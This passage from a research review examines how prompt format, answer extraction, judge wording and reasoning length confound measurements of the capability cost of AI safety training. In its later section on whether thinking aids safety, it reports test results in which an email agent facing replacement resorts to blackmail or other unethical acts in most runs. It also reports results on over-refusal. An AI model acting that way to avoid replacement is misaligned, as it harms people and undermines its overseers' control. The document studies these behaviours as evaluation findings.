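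The first three rows of the table are safety scores, so MMLU is a better guide to how format could affect a claimed capability gain. All five models scored 7 to 11 points higher on MMLU with multiple choice. If a safety method's scaffold restores answer options that the baseline's prompt left out, a nine-point gain could appear without any change in the model's knowledge. If the scaffold instead leaves out options that the baseline's prompt included, the drop would look like an alignment tax. But some MMLU questions make little sense without their options. Removing three questions whose wording referred to the options reduced the multiple-choice advantage under direct prompting from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

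The matched experiment also included a scaffold in which three calls each answered the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. With multiple-choice answers, the scaffold and a single call each gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100. With open answers, the scaffold gave 837 and the single call gave 843. The extra calls alone therefore made little difference to these totals when the question stayed intact.

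In another experiment, Gringras compared three scaffolds that each made four calls but gave minimal, moderate or aggressive instructions to look for bias or misconceptions. Compared with direct prompting, the aggressive bias instructions lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Models often answered that they couldn't tell even when the passage contained the answer. The aggressive misconception instructions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, including by 18.7 points in Llama 4. But Llama 4 gained 10.3 points with the minimal instructions too, so comparing only with direct prompting would have overstated the effect of searching for misconceptions.

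Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced map-reduce's effect from −7.3 to −5.6 points. Averages also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Required output structure

Some safety methods make the model fill in fields or follow headings, such as a list of possible harms followed by an answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that formats such as JSON significantly reduced models' reasoning ability, and that stricter formats generally reduced it more.

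Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without mentioning JSON or describing the fields. On the last-letter task, Llama-3-8B scored below 10% in the original JSON test and about 70% in plain text. With a clear prompt and an example, it scored 73% when asked for JSON and 77% when software enforced the format. The test had only 150 questions, so Kurt's evidence that enforcement helps is weak. But the original 60-point gap is far too large to be chance, and a poor prompt seems to have caused most of it.

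Newer studies disagree about whether accuracy falls because a format is requested or because it is enforced. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones. In the open-weight models, asking for a structured answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens that would break the format lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on grade-school maths. Asking for JSON did little harm, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

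Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues used harder maths problems and several kinds of format instructions. On those problems, asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9.1 points. Researchers probably can't reuse another study's correction for format, even if that study tested the same model.

Most of the recent commercial models did better. Without enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 1.2 to 2.5 points higher with structured answers than with free ones. On a set of logic puzzles, asking for JSON raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 13.5 points. Lee and colleagues examined 100 cases where this model's structured answer was right and its free answer was wrong, and found real reasoning errors in most of the free answers. A safety method that adds a similar template could therefore improve reasoning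 even if its safety content contributed nothing.

The format can also change how much compute the model uses. In the open-weight models, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers were most likely to turn wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. For one model, an XML template, which marks each field with tags, raised the median length from 160 tokens for a set of free answers to more than 2,000, and accuracy also rose. A researcher who matched only the token limits would miss this difference in length.

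In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) separated the effect of the JSON structure from the effect of the instructions that came with it. The JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach and check each step. A control prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard maths problems, averaged over three runs.

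| Model | Short request to reason | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The longer instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON structure lowered it by another 28. Most of Haiku's total loss came from answers that hit the token limit. That may also be why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on similar problems, since their JSON template required only reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan allowed it four times as many tokens, so the token limit can't explain that loss.

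Fan concludes that structure lowers the accuracy of models working near the limit of their ability. The Haiku result fits this conclusion poorly, since Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate without JSON. On competition maths, the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven answers out of 133, so stronger models may also lose accuracy on hard enough problems. But Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

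Letting the model reason freely before it formats the answer often removes most of the loss. In Fan's experiments, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues used a second call to put a finished answer into the required format, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Researchers can apply the same formatting step to both arms, as long as they count its tokens towards both budgets.

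### Extracting and judging the answer

A scoring program that looks for the answer in a fixed place or form may miss a correct one. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four older models with five prompt templates and collected 140,000 responses. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst template was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. When Phi-4 had to return JSON without other markup, 85.3% of its responses began with a code-block marker. The program could parse only 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%.

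Mehta padded the prompts with spaces to make their lengths similar. The average gap between templates hardly changed among prompts whose token counts were within 5% of each other, so prompt length wasn't the main cause. Responses were limited to 24 tokens, which probably made the problem much worse than it would be in an ordinary evaluation.

Related models can also differ sharply in how often a program can read their answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program could not read 97.6% of ARC-Challenge responses from the smallest EuroLLM model but could read all of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. Safety training could similarly change how a model presents its answers, and so change its score even if its knowledge stayed the same.

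Number formats cause subtler errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extractor for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. It would turn the German answer "1.000" (one thousand) into 1.

Methods that lengthen the response also make scoring harder, because the model may mention several answers before choosing one. Gringras's program took the last valid answer instead of the first. This raised Llama 4's BBQ score in one test from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores barely changed. If a safety prompt made a model discuss the options before answering, a program that took the first answer would wrongly record a large drop in the model's score.

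Gringras also found a bug while testing commercial software for building agents. When the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it accepted any standalone capital letter, so it read a response beginning "I can determine that" as the answer "I". Because one product tended to answer in full sentences and another in single letters, this bug created a 48-point gap between them. Correcting the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. A separate bug left the answer options out of the prompt, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the products appeared to make models more biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading the raw prompts and responses.

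The choice of scorer can change a study's conclusions. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals by keyword, while the latest version uses a language-model judge for the refusal benchmark. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. One result for DeepSeek changed from a 14.2-point fall to a 3.6-point rise, and the measured rate of information leaking through sub-questions changed from 39.3% to 4.4%. Map-reduce reduced over-refusal under both scorers, by 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

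Language-model judges are also somewhat sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges differently worded versions of the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both versions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and these judges were choosing between responses. Hua and colleagues' judges had an easier task because they were given the correct answer, and replacing one judge with another hardly changed the ARC-Challenge scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that rewording a judge's instructions could reverse a conclusion about which model is better. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this sensitivity before relying on a judge to remove sensitivity elsewhere.

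### Controls

The most direct control is to test every combination of method and format. Suppose the invented prompt about harms also tells the model to put its final answer on its own line. The researcher should run that formatting instruction without the text about harms, and the text about harms without the formatting instruction. The scores might be:

| | Original format | Answer on its own line |
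|---|---|---|
| Without the text about harms | 60 | 63 |
| With the text about harms | 60 | 63 |

In the table, the full safety prompt scores three points higher than the original prompt, and all of that gain comes from the format. If the last score were 66, the text about harms would add three points in the new format and none in the old. The researcher should then report the effect in each format, because an average of 1.5 points would hide the difference.

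Some methods need a particular format to work. A method that requires a list of possible harms needs a field for it, so the placebo should use the same headings and answer fields. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) uses similar controls to compare two ways of presenting a scientific theory to a model. Both versions contain the same propositions, and the model has to write its program in the same strict language. The researchers run the program on fixed numerical tests, so they need no answer extractor or judge. However, the words around the propositions still differ and could affect the result.

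Researchers should also run several equivalent prompts in each arm. If scores vary between prompts with standard deviation σ, and each arm uses k independently chosen prompts, this variation adds a standard error of

σ√(2 ÷ k)

to the difference between the arms. With σ at one point, a single prompt per arm gives 1.4 points, and ten prompts give about 0.45. Using the same ten prompts in both arms can reduce this further, because a prompt that is easy for one arm may also be easy for the other. This may work less well for methods that train the model. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, and a trained model may differ from its baseline in the same way. The researcher should report the average and the range.

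The same program should extract answers from both arms, and it should accept any reasonable way of writing the answer. Srivastava and colleagues checked 500 responses by hand and found that their program extracted an answer from 98.7% of them. For a safety method, researchers should check each arm separately, since a high overall rate could hide many failures in one arm. If the test compares multiple choice with open answers, the same judge can grade both, ideally without being told which arm a response came from.

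The treatment of unreadable answers can reverse a result. Srivastava and colleagues excluded them from their accuracy figures, while *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong because they partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. Suppose the program can't read ten of the baseline's 100 answers and five of the safety arm's:

| | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Score if unreadable answers are wrong | Score if they are excluded |
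|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Safety prompt | 63 | 32 | 5 | 63.0% | 66.3% |

The safety prompt gains three points under one scoring rule and loses 0.4 under the other. Gringras's data contain a similar reversal on the multiple-choice safety tests. The scaffold with simple tools lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 when Gringras excluded them. Reporting both scores and the number of unreadable answers reveals such cases. Excluding unreadable answers can introduce bias, as it does with unfinished ones. The safety-prompt example has only 15 unreadable answers, so the researcher should read them. If seven of the baseline's ten and three of the safety arm's five turned out to be right, the baseline would score 67 and the safety arm 66.

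Finally, researchers should tune the layout and answer instructions of both prompts equally. Sclar and colleagues' software, FormatSpread, makes this fairly cheap. It uses half of a fixed number of test questions to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and it tries promising formats more often. Searching 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. A researcher could give each arm the same search budget.

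## Safety training that lengthens or shortens reasoning

Shorter reasoning can make safety training look more damaging than it is. Suppose a reasoning model solves 63 of 100 maths problems at 800 tokens each. After safety training, it writes only 500 tokens per problem and solves 60, but it still solves 63 when it writes 800. A researcher who compares only the scores would report a tax of three points, but the compute-equivalent tax is zero.

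Safety training could easily shorten a model's reasoning, because refusing a request takes little reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own safe responses, the responses to harmful prompts were consistently shorter than those to harmless ones. A model trained on many short traces may also reason more briefly on maths problems. Training that lengthens traces can also make capability scores misleading. The extra length may raise the score enough to hide some damage, or lower it by pushing answers past a token limit.

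### The safety tax and the dispute over SafeChain

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-instruct, on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, for five epochs each. One set came from SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about the request before refusing. They made the other set, DirectRefusal, themselves, and every reasoning trace in it is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" The table's last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

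| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (no reasoning training) | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's score by 31 points, and SafeChain lowered it by seven. DirectRefusal's drop may be larger because it taught the model to skip its reasoning on every question, harmful or not. Huang and colleagues show a one-sentence trace from the trained model answering a question about a swear word, but they don't report how much the model wrote on the benchmarks, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

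Skipped reasoning probably explains only part of the loss, since the DirectRefusal model scored eight points below Qwen-32B-instruct, which never had reasoning training. Some of the rest may come from refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on DirectRefusal and tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model answered all of them before this training but only about half afterwards. Over-refusal may be much less common on maths problems, since they rarely sound dangerous.

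The SafeChain result is more contentious. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset and reported that training on it made two reasoning models safer while preserving their performance on six maths and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues point out that some of the scores rose, and they present their own result as contradicting SafeChain's, but the two experiments differed. The full dataset has about 40,000 examples, with both harmful and harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all of them harmful, so their model trained only on requests it should turn down. They also used different models and a partly different set of benchmarks.

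The effect depended on the model even within their study. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1.01 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, or two questions out of 198. A DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text from a related model does less damage. The training also reduced harmful answers by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers rising from 29.5% to 30.5%.

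Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained five smaller models on the original SafeChain responses. The average score over five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.4 to 12.7 points for four of the models and rose from 84.04% to 84.26% for the fifth, Qwen3-8B.

That small gain came entirely from the programming test HumanEval, where the score rose from 82.9% to 92.7%. The other four scores fell. But *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a HumanEval score of 92.7% for Qwen3-8B with no safety training, and 90.2% after SafeChain. The original model's score in Fu and colleagues' test therefore looks about ten points too low. Fu and colleagues ran the coding tests with a penalty on repeated words, to stop long traces from looping, and this may have hurt the original model more than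 the trained one. If so, SafeChain training helped the model cope with the test settings and may not have improved its programming.

Outside maths and code, the results are also mixed. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), SafeChain training raised a question-answering score from 71.7% to 73.9% and a summarisation score from 12.3 to 13.8, but lowered a multilingual score from 61.8% to 59.7%. SafeChain training seems to lower most models' maths and science scores by a few points, and the occasional gains are too scattered to support a general claim of a negative tax.

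### Accuracy beside reasoning length

Mao and colleagues report the average number of tokens each model generated on the benchmarks, which *Safety Tax* does not. The table covers three sizes of Qwen3 and three kinds of safety training. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning traces about written safety policies, and SAFEPATH teaches a model to begin with "Let's think about safety first".

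| Model | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7,554 | 57.3% | 14,895 | 77.5% |
| with SafeChain | 5,105 | 52.3% | 12,533 | 66.3% |
| with SAFEPATH | 4,869 | 55.6% | 11,817 | 67.9% |
| with STAR-1 | 3,449 | 57.3% | 12,338 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,585 | 63.1% | 14,420 | 77.9% |
| with SafeChain | 4,688 | 57.6% | 12,373 | 71.3% |
| with SAFEPATH | 4,379 | 57.8% | 10,939 | 70.4% |
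| with STAR-1 | 2,736 | 56.3% | 11,012 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,151 | 65.7% | 12,634 | 81.7% |
| with SafeChain | 5,589 | 54.3% | 11,198 | 71.7% |
| with SAFEPATH | 3,926 | 62.4% | 10,200 | 70.3% |
| with STAR-1 | 3,564 | 54.6% | 11,863 | 72.9% |

On AIME, all nine safety-trained models wrote less than the original model and scored lower. They may have lost points because they ended their reasoning too soon, but these results alone don't establish that.

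The GPQA results don't fit that explanation nearly as well. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by more than half without changing its score. SafeChain cut it by a third, and the score fell five points. After training with one of Mao and colleagues' own methods, the same model wrote 5,213 tokens, about as many tokens as after SafeChain, but scored 56.8%.

Qwen3-32B's outputs on GPQA were slightly longer after SafeChain training, but its score still fell 11 points. This would be the best evidence against the length explanation, but the figures may contain a copying error, because the model's GPQA and AIME scores are identical to those listed for SafeKey, a different safety method.

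Even a perfect correlation between shorter traces and lower scores wouldn't show that shortening caused the loss, because nobody set the lengths independently. The training changed the model's parameters, which affected both length and accuracy. A model that has become worse at chemistry might stop reasoning sooner, in which case the lost ability would be shortening the traces. Average lengths also don't show which questions lost tokens. The score would drop if training cut 500 tokens from a question the model was about to solve, but not if it cut 5,000 from one the model was never going to solve.

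SafeChain's five-point loss on Qwen3-8B could also be due to chance. The version of GPQA used here has 198 questions. If one model was right and the other wrong on a fifth of them, the margin of error would be about six points for a single attempt, and somewhat less for the two attempts that Mao and colleagues averaged. The loss is within or close to that margin.

The two definitions of the tax also give different results for STAR-1. STAR-1 training did not lower Qwen3-8B's GPQA score, so there is no tax by score. The trained model reached 57.3% with 54% fewer tokens, which could be called a compute-equivalent tax of −54%. That figure assumes the original model needed all 7,554 tokens to reach its score. If the original model could have reached the same score with 3,500 tokens when asked to be brief, the true figure is close to zero.

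### Restoring the original length

The direct test is to extend the trained model's reasoning to its original length. For Qwen3-8B after SafeChain, a researcher could use budget forcing until the model writes as many tokens on each GPQA question as the original did, about 7,554 on average. The researcher should also apply budget forcing to the original model, in case the forcing itself changes scores. If the trained model recovers from 52.3% to 57.3% and the original model's score does not change, shorter reasoning explains the loss.

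The opposite test holds the original model to the trained model's length. If the original scores x at about 5,105 tokens, the five-point loss splits into two parts:

57.3 − 52.3 = (57.3 − x) + (x − 52.3).

The first bracket is the loss from shortening the original model's reasoning, and the second is the loss from the training at equal length. The shorter length would explain the whole drop if x were 52.3 and none of it if x were 57.3. The two tests may disagree if the training changed how much the model gains from extra tokens, so it's worth running both.

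Both tests are imperfect because forcing a length can waste tokens or cut off useful reasoning. A model that has learned to plan its reasoning for a requested length would allow a better test.

In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to L1, a model already trained to follow instructions like "Think for 1,000 tokens". They used versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on SafeChain prompts, adding a random target between 0 and 4,000 tokens to each prompt. The reward combined a safety score from Llama-Guard, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe, with a penalty for missing the target.

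They tested reasoning lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Before safety training, L1's accuracy rose steadily with length on GPQA and on law-school admission questions, but on AIME it levelled off after about 2,048 tokens. On 60 requests designed to get around safety training, both the original and the safety-trained models gave safe responses more often at longer lengths.

This experiment has almost everything needed to address the dispute over the safety tax, but it doesn't compare accuracy before and after safety training at the same length. Balaji and colleagues focus instead on whether models stored at lower numerical precision keep their skill and safety. Their chart of AIME scores might have allowed the comparison, but they attribute the results to the safety-trained model in the caption and mostly to the original model in the text. Anyone with both models could run the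 comparison by asking them the same questions at each of the four lengths.

### Methods that report a smaller tax

Several recent papers claim methods that avoid most of the safety tax, and they mostly attribute the tax to something other than reasoning length. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes it to a mismatch between the safety examples and the model's own writing style. Its method, DGR, has the model restate each example in its own words before training on it. Training on the ordinary DirectRefusal examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter s1.1's average score over four benchmarks from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated examples lowered it only to 48.7% and made the model nearly as safe.

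Length could explain part of this improvement. A reasoning model that has to restate "I should not answer this question!" may well write several sentences, so the new examples may have taught it to think for longer, as well as to write in a more familiar style. To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared each trained model's answers to maths problems with the original model's. Two of their four measures count overlapping words or phrases. A one-line answer shares few words with a page of working, whatever its style, so those measures would fall if the model wrote less. The main text doesn't report reasoning lengths.

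The scores may also be unreliable. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained s1.1 scored 28.7%, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, perhaps because its traces often hit the token limit. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2%, while a vote over eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.7% in Mirzaei's study. Voting can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so the test probably missed many correct answers from models that don't write long traces. A model that has learned to answer after one sentence could lose points in the same way.

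Scores also seem to vary a lot between training runs. Two experiments in the paper each include a model trained on 600 unmodified DirectRefusal examples, apparently with the same settings. One model scored 16.4% and the other 29.0%.

With a lighter form of fine-tuning, DGR raised the average score from 57.8% to 59.2%, a small negative tax, and the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.7%. Most of the gain in the average came from GPQA, where five points is about ten questions. The same light training on unmodified examples left the average at 58.0% and the model as unsafe as before, so the strength of the training matters separately from the wording of the examples.

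Fu and colleagues argue that training on fixed examples contributes to the tax, even when the model wrote the examples. In their method, OPSA, the model writes a fresh response to each prompt. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees a safety instruction, then provides a correction at every token. With prompts from the same source, OPSA scored an average of 3.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning and 4.0 points higher on a combined safety score across five models.

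Compared with the untrained models, OPSA lowered the average reasoning score in three cases and raised it in two. The larger rise was for Qwen3-8B, from 84.0% to 86.6%. The gain again came from the coding tests, including HumanEval, where the original model's score seems too low. The maths and science scores fell slightly. The main text doesn't report reasoning lengths, so OPSA may also preserve scores partly by preserving longer traces.

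*ThinkSafe* does report lengths, but for its training responses. Its tests allow up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so unfinished answers are less of a concern than with a 5,000-token limit. Sun and colleagues begin *SAVeR²* with a warm-up stage that teaches the model to reason about safety, which could also lengthen its traces on ordinary problems.

Mao and colleagues come closest to providing the necessary data, since they list tokens and accuracy for the same benchmarks. One of their methods kept the average length of Qwen3-32B's AIME traces within 1% of the original, and the score rose from 81.7% to 82.1%. On GPQA, the same method shortened the traces by 6% and lowered the score by 3.3 points. A large change in average length can't explain either score change, although traces could still have become longer on some questions and shorter on others.

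### Whether longer thinking makes models safer

Developers might pay for longer reasoning traces if thinking made models safer. The evidence on length alone is mixed. Balaji and colleagues found that safety rose with length. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the reverse in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. As the limit on reasoning fell from 1,024 tokens to single digits, the models complied with fewer of the harmful requests in the StrongReject test, and they complied least with reasoning switched off. On disguised requests, compliance stayed high until the limit was very low.

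Jiang and colleagues found both patterns in the same family of models. The models were safest when the software gave them an empty reasoning trace. They were also safer than usual when it made them keep thinking until they had either tried to stop ten times or reached 10,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model a chance to notice where its reasoning has gone wrong. Part of the benefit of an empty trace could come from confused or useless answers, which also count as safe.

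Comparing responses that include thinking with those that don't is less informative. After training on reasoning data, a 3-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) thought before 46% of its responses. Of the responses with thinking, 41.7% were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the others. But the model chose when to think. If it tends to think about requests it would fulfil anyway and refuse the rest immediately, the same gap would appear even if thinking did no harm.

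Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran more careful tests on four open-weight reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning trace whether the model would eventually refuse. They report AUROC values between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant response, so guessing would give 0.5. The first word itself predicted refusal poorly, with values mostly near 0.5, so the information was in the model's internal state.

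Ri and colleagues acknowledge that many requests are so clear that they need no deliberation, so an early prediction doesn't make the thinking useless. They therefore cut traces short and sampled eight final answers from each partial trace. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a 95-to-5 split gives 0.19.

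Switching thinking on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. For the rest, it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. With thinking on, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused more of both. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

Ri and colleagues also tested nine safety methods on the four models, and none of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Inserting SAFEPATH's phrase at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's trace cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. ThinkSafe training cut harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. A maths benchmark wouldn't measure over-refusal, so a method can show almost no loss of reasoning ability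 while the model refuses many harmless questions.

One reason may be that models don't use their traces to explore. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined four reasoning models and found that most traces stayed safe throughout. The models rarely considered a harmful path and then turned back, as they might with a wrong approach to a maths problem. The paper argues that this contributes to over-refusal.

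The best evidence that thinking can help comes from *SIGMA*, by Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (October 2026). They had Qwen3.6-27B write its own ethical dilemmas and grade its own responses against a written set of principles. They then trained it on the results, with either supervised fine-tuning on its best responses or reinforcement learning. To find out how much the trained models relied on thinking, they repeated the safety tests with thinking switched off.

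Agentic Misalignment, the test in the first column, measures how often an email agent that faces replacement resorts to blackmail or other unethical acts. AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks and how well it completes harmless ones. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model ends with the right answer after a user challenges its response. Each cell gives the result first with thinking on, then with it off.

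| Model | Unethical acts | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | Right answer after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1% → 84.0% | 22.6 → 22.4 | 76.6 → 77.9 | 84.2% → 70.5% |
| SIGMA, supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% → 38.4% | 14.8 → 9.5 | 76.7 → 66.4 | 86.3% → 72.4% |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 9.0% → 32.5% | 14.9 → 12.3 | 76.9 → 75.1 | 85.9% → 71.1% |

When the models didn't think first, the rate of unethical acts rose by 35 points in the fine-tuned model but by only 5 in the original. The original model behaved unethically in 79.1% of runs even when it thought before acting, so thinking alone wasn't enough. The training seems to have changed what the model did with its thinking. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with a version of deliberative alignment, in which it learns to reason about the written principles, and unethical acts fell to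 11.6%.

The other columns are closer to what Ri and colleagues found. Without thinking, the model trained by reinforcement learning did less harm on AgentHarm but also completed fewer harmless tasks, and a score combining the two barely changed. All three models did better on a test of power-seeking with thinking off, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more refusals. Turning thinking off reduced accuracy after a user's challenge about as much in the original model as in the trained ones, so the safety training didn't create the benefit of thinking on that test.

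Ri and colleagues tested decisions to refuse or comply with a single request, which a model can often make as soon as it has read the prompt. The email agent has to recognize during a task that a useful step would hurt someone. Thinking may matter more for that kind of decision, though SIGMA's model was also larger and newer than the ones Ri and colleagues used.

Switching thinking off removes both the safety reasoning and the extra computation, so the SIGMA test can't show which one the model needed. The test also puts the fine-tuned model in an unfamiliar situation, since every training example included a trace. A model trained to act well without thinking might do better than 38.4%. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could keep thinking on and have the trained model reason about the practical side of the task for about as many tokens.

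Zhang and colleagues say general capability was preserved. GPQA fell from 85.2% to 82.0% with supervised fine-tuning, a drop of about six questions, and to 84.2% with reinforcement learning. MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points with supervised fine-tuning and rose by 0.2 with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues don't give token counts with these scores, so it isn't clear whether the fine-tuned model became slightly worse at science or just wrote less.

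## How common these confounds are in reported capability gains

No published audit seems to have measured how often papers that report both a safety gain and a capability gain omit controls for compute, content or format. The closest audits cover related research and record what papers disclose, not whether their conclusions hold.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) checked 240 language-processing papers that reported their use of GPUs. Only 92 (38.3%) gave any indication of how much computation the work had used, such as running time, number of runs or tokens. Those 92 reported such different quantities that they couldn't be converted to a common unit.

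*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model judged competing systems. About 46% of the eligible papers reported uncertainty and about 20% reported replication. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with manual spot checks about 88% of the time. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an audit of 159 medical papers about language models. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's answers.

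None of these rates can substitute for the missing one, because safety researchers may report more or less than other researchers do. Individual papers can show how the confounds arise, but not how common they are.

### How exposed a score is to extra compute

Extra output can't raise a score if the model writes nothing, as in multiple-choice tests scored by the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. These scores can still be confounded, because a safety text after the question gives the model more tokens to process, and Hua and colleagues found that probability scoring can be very sensitive to format.

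*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues that Berg and colleagues quoted, made an early claim of a negative tax based largely on tests with fixed or very short answers. RLHF raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples, but left them about the same when it did. Worked examples show a model what sort of answer the test requires. RLHF may have taught the models much the same thing, in which case part of the gain was a format effect.

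Inference compute is more likely to confound a comparison when the model writes freely before it answers, because safety training can change how much it writes. This includes multiple-choice questions if the model reasons before it picks a letter. The main results in OpenAI's deliberative alignment paper (Guan and colleagues, 2024) compare o1 with models such as GPT-4o, so they also mix the effect of the training with the effect of o1's longer reasoning traces. But those results were about resistance to harmful requests and fewer needless refusals, not higher scores on maths or science.

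Procedures that call the model many times can add the most compute, but they can also be the easiest to compare at equal compute. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared ways of choosing among 1,860 solutions to each maths problem. A reward model trained on human ratings of every step picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. They called this a negative alignment tax because they also consider step-by-step supervision safer.

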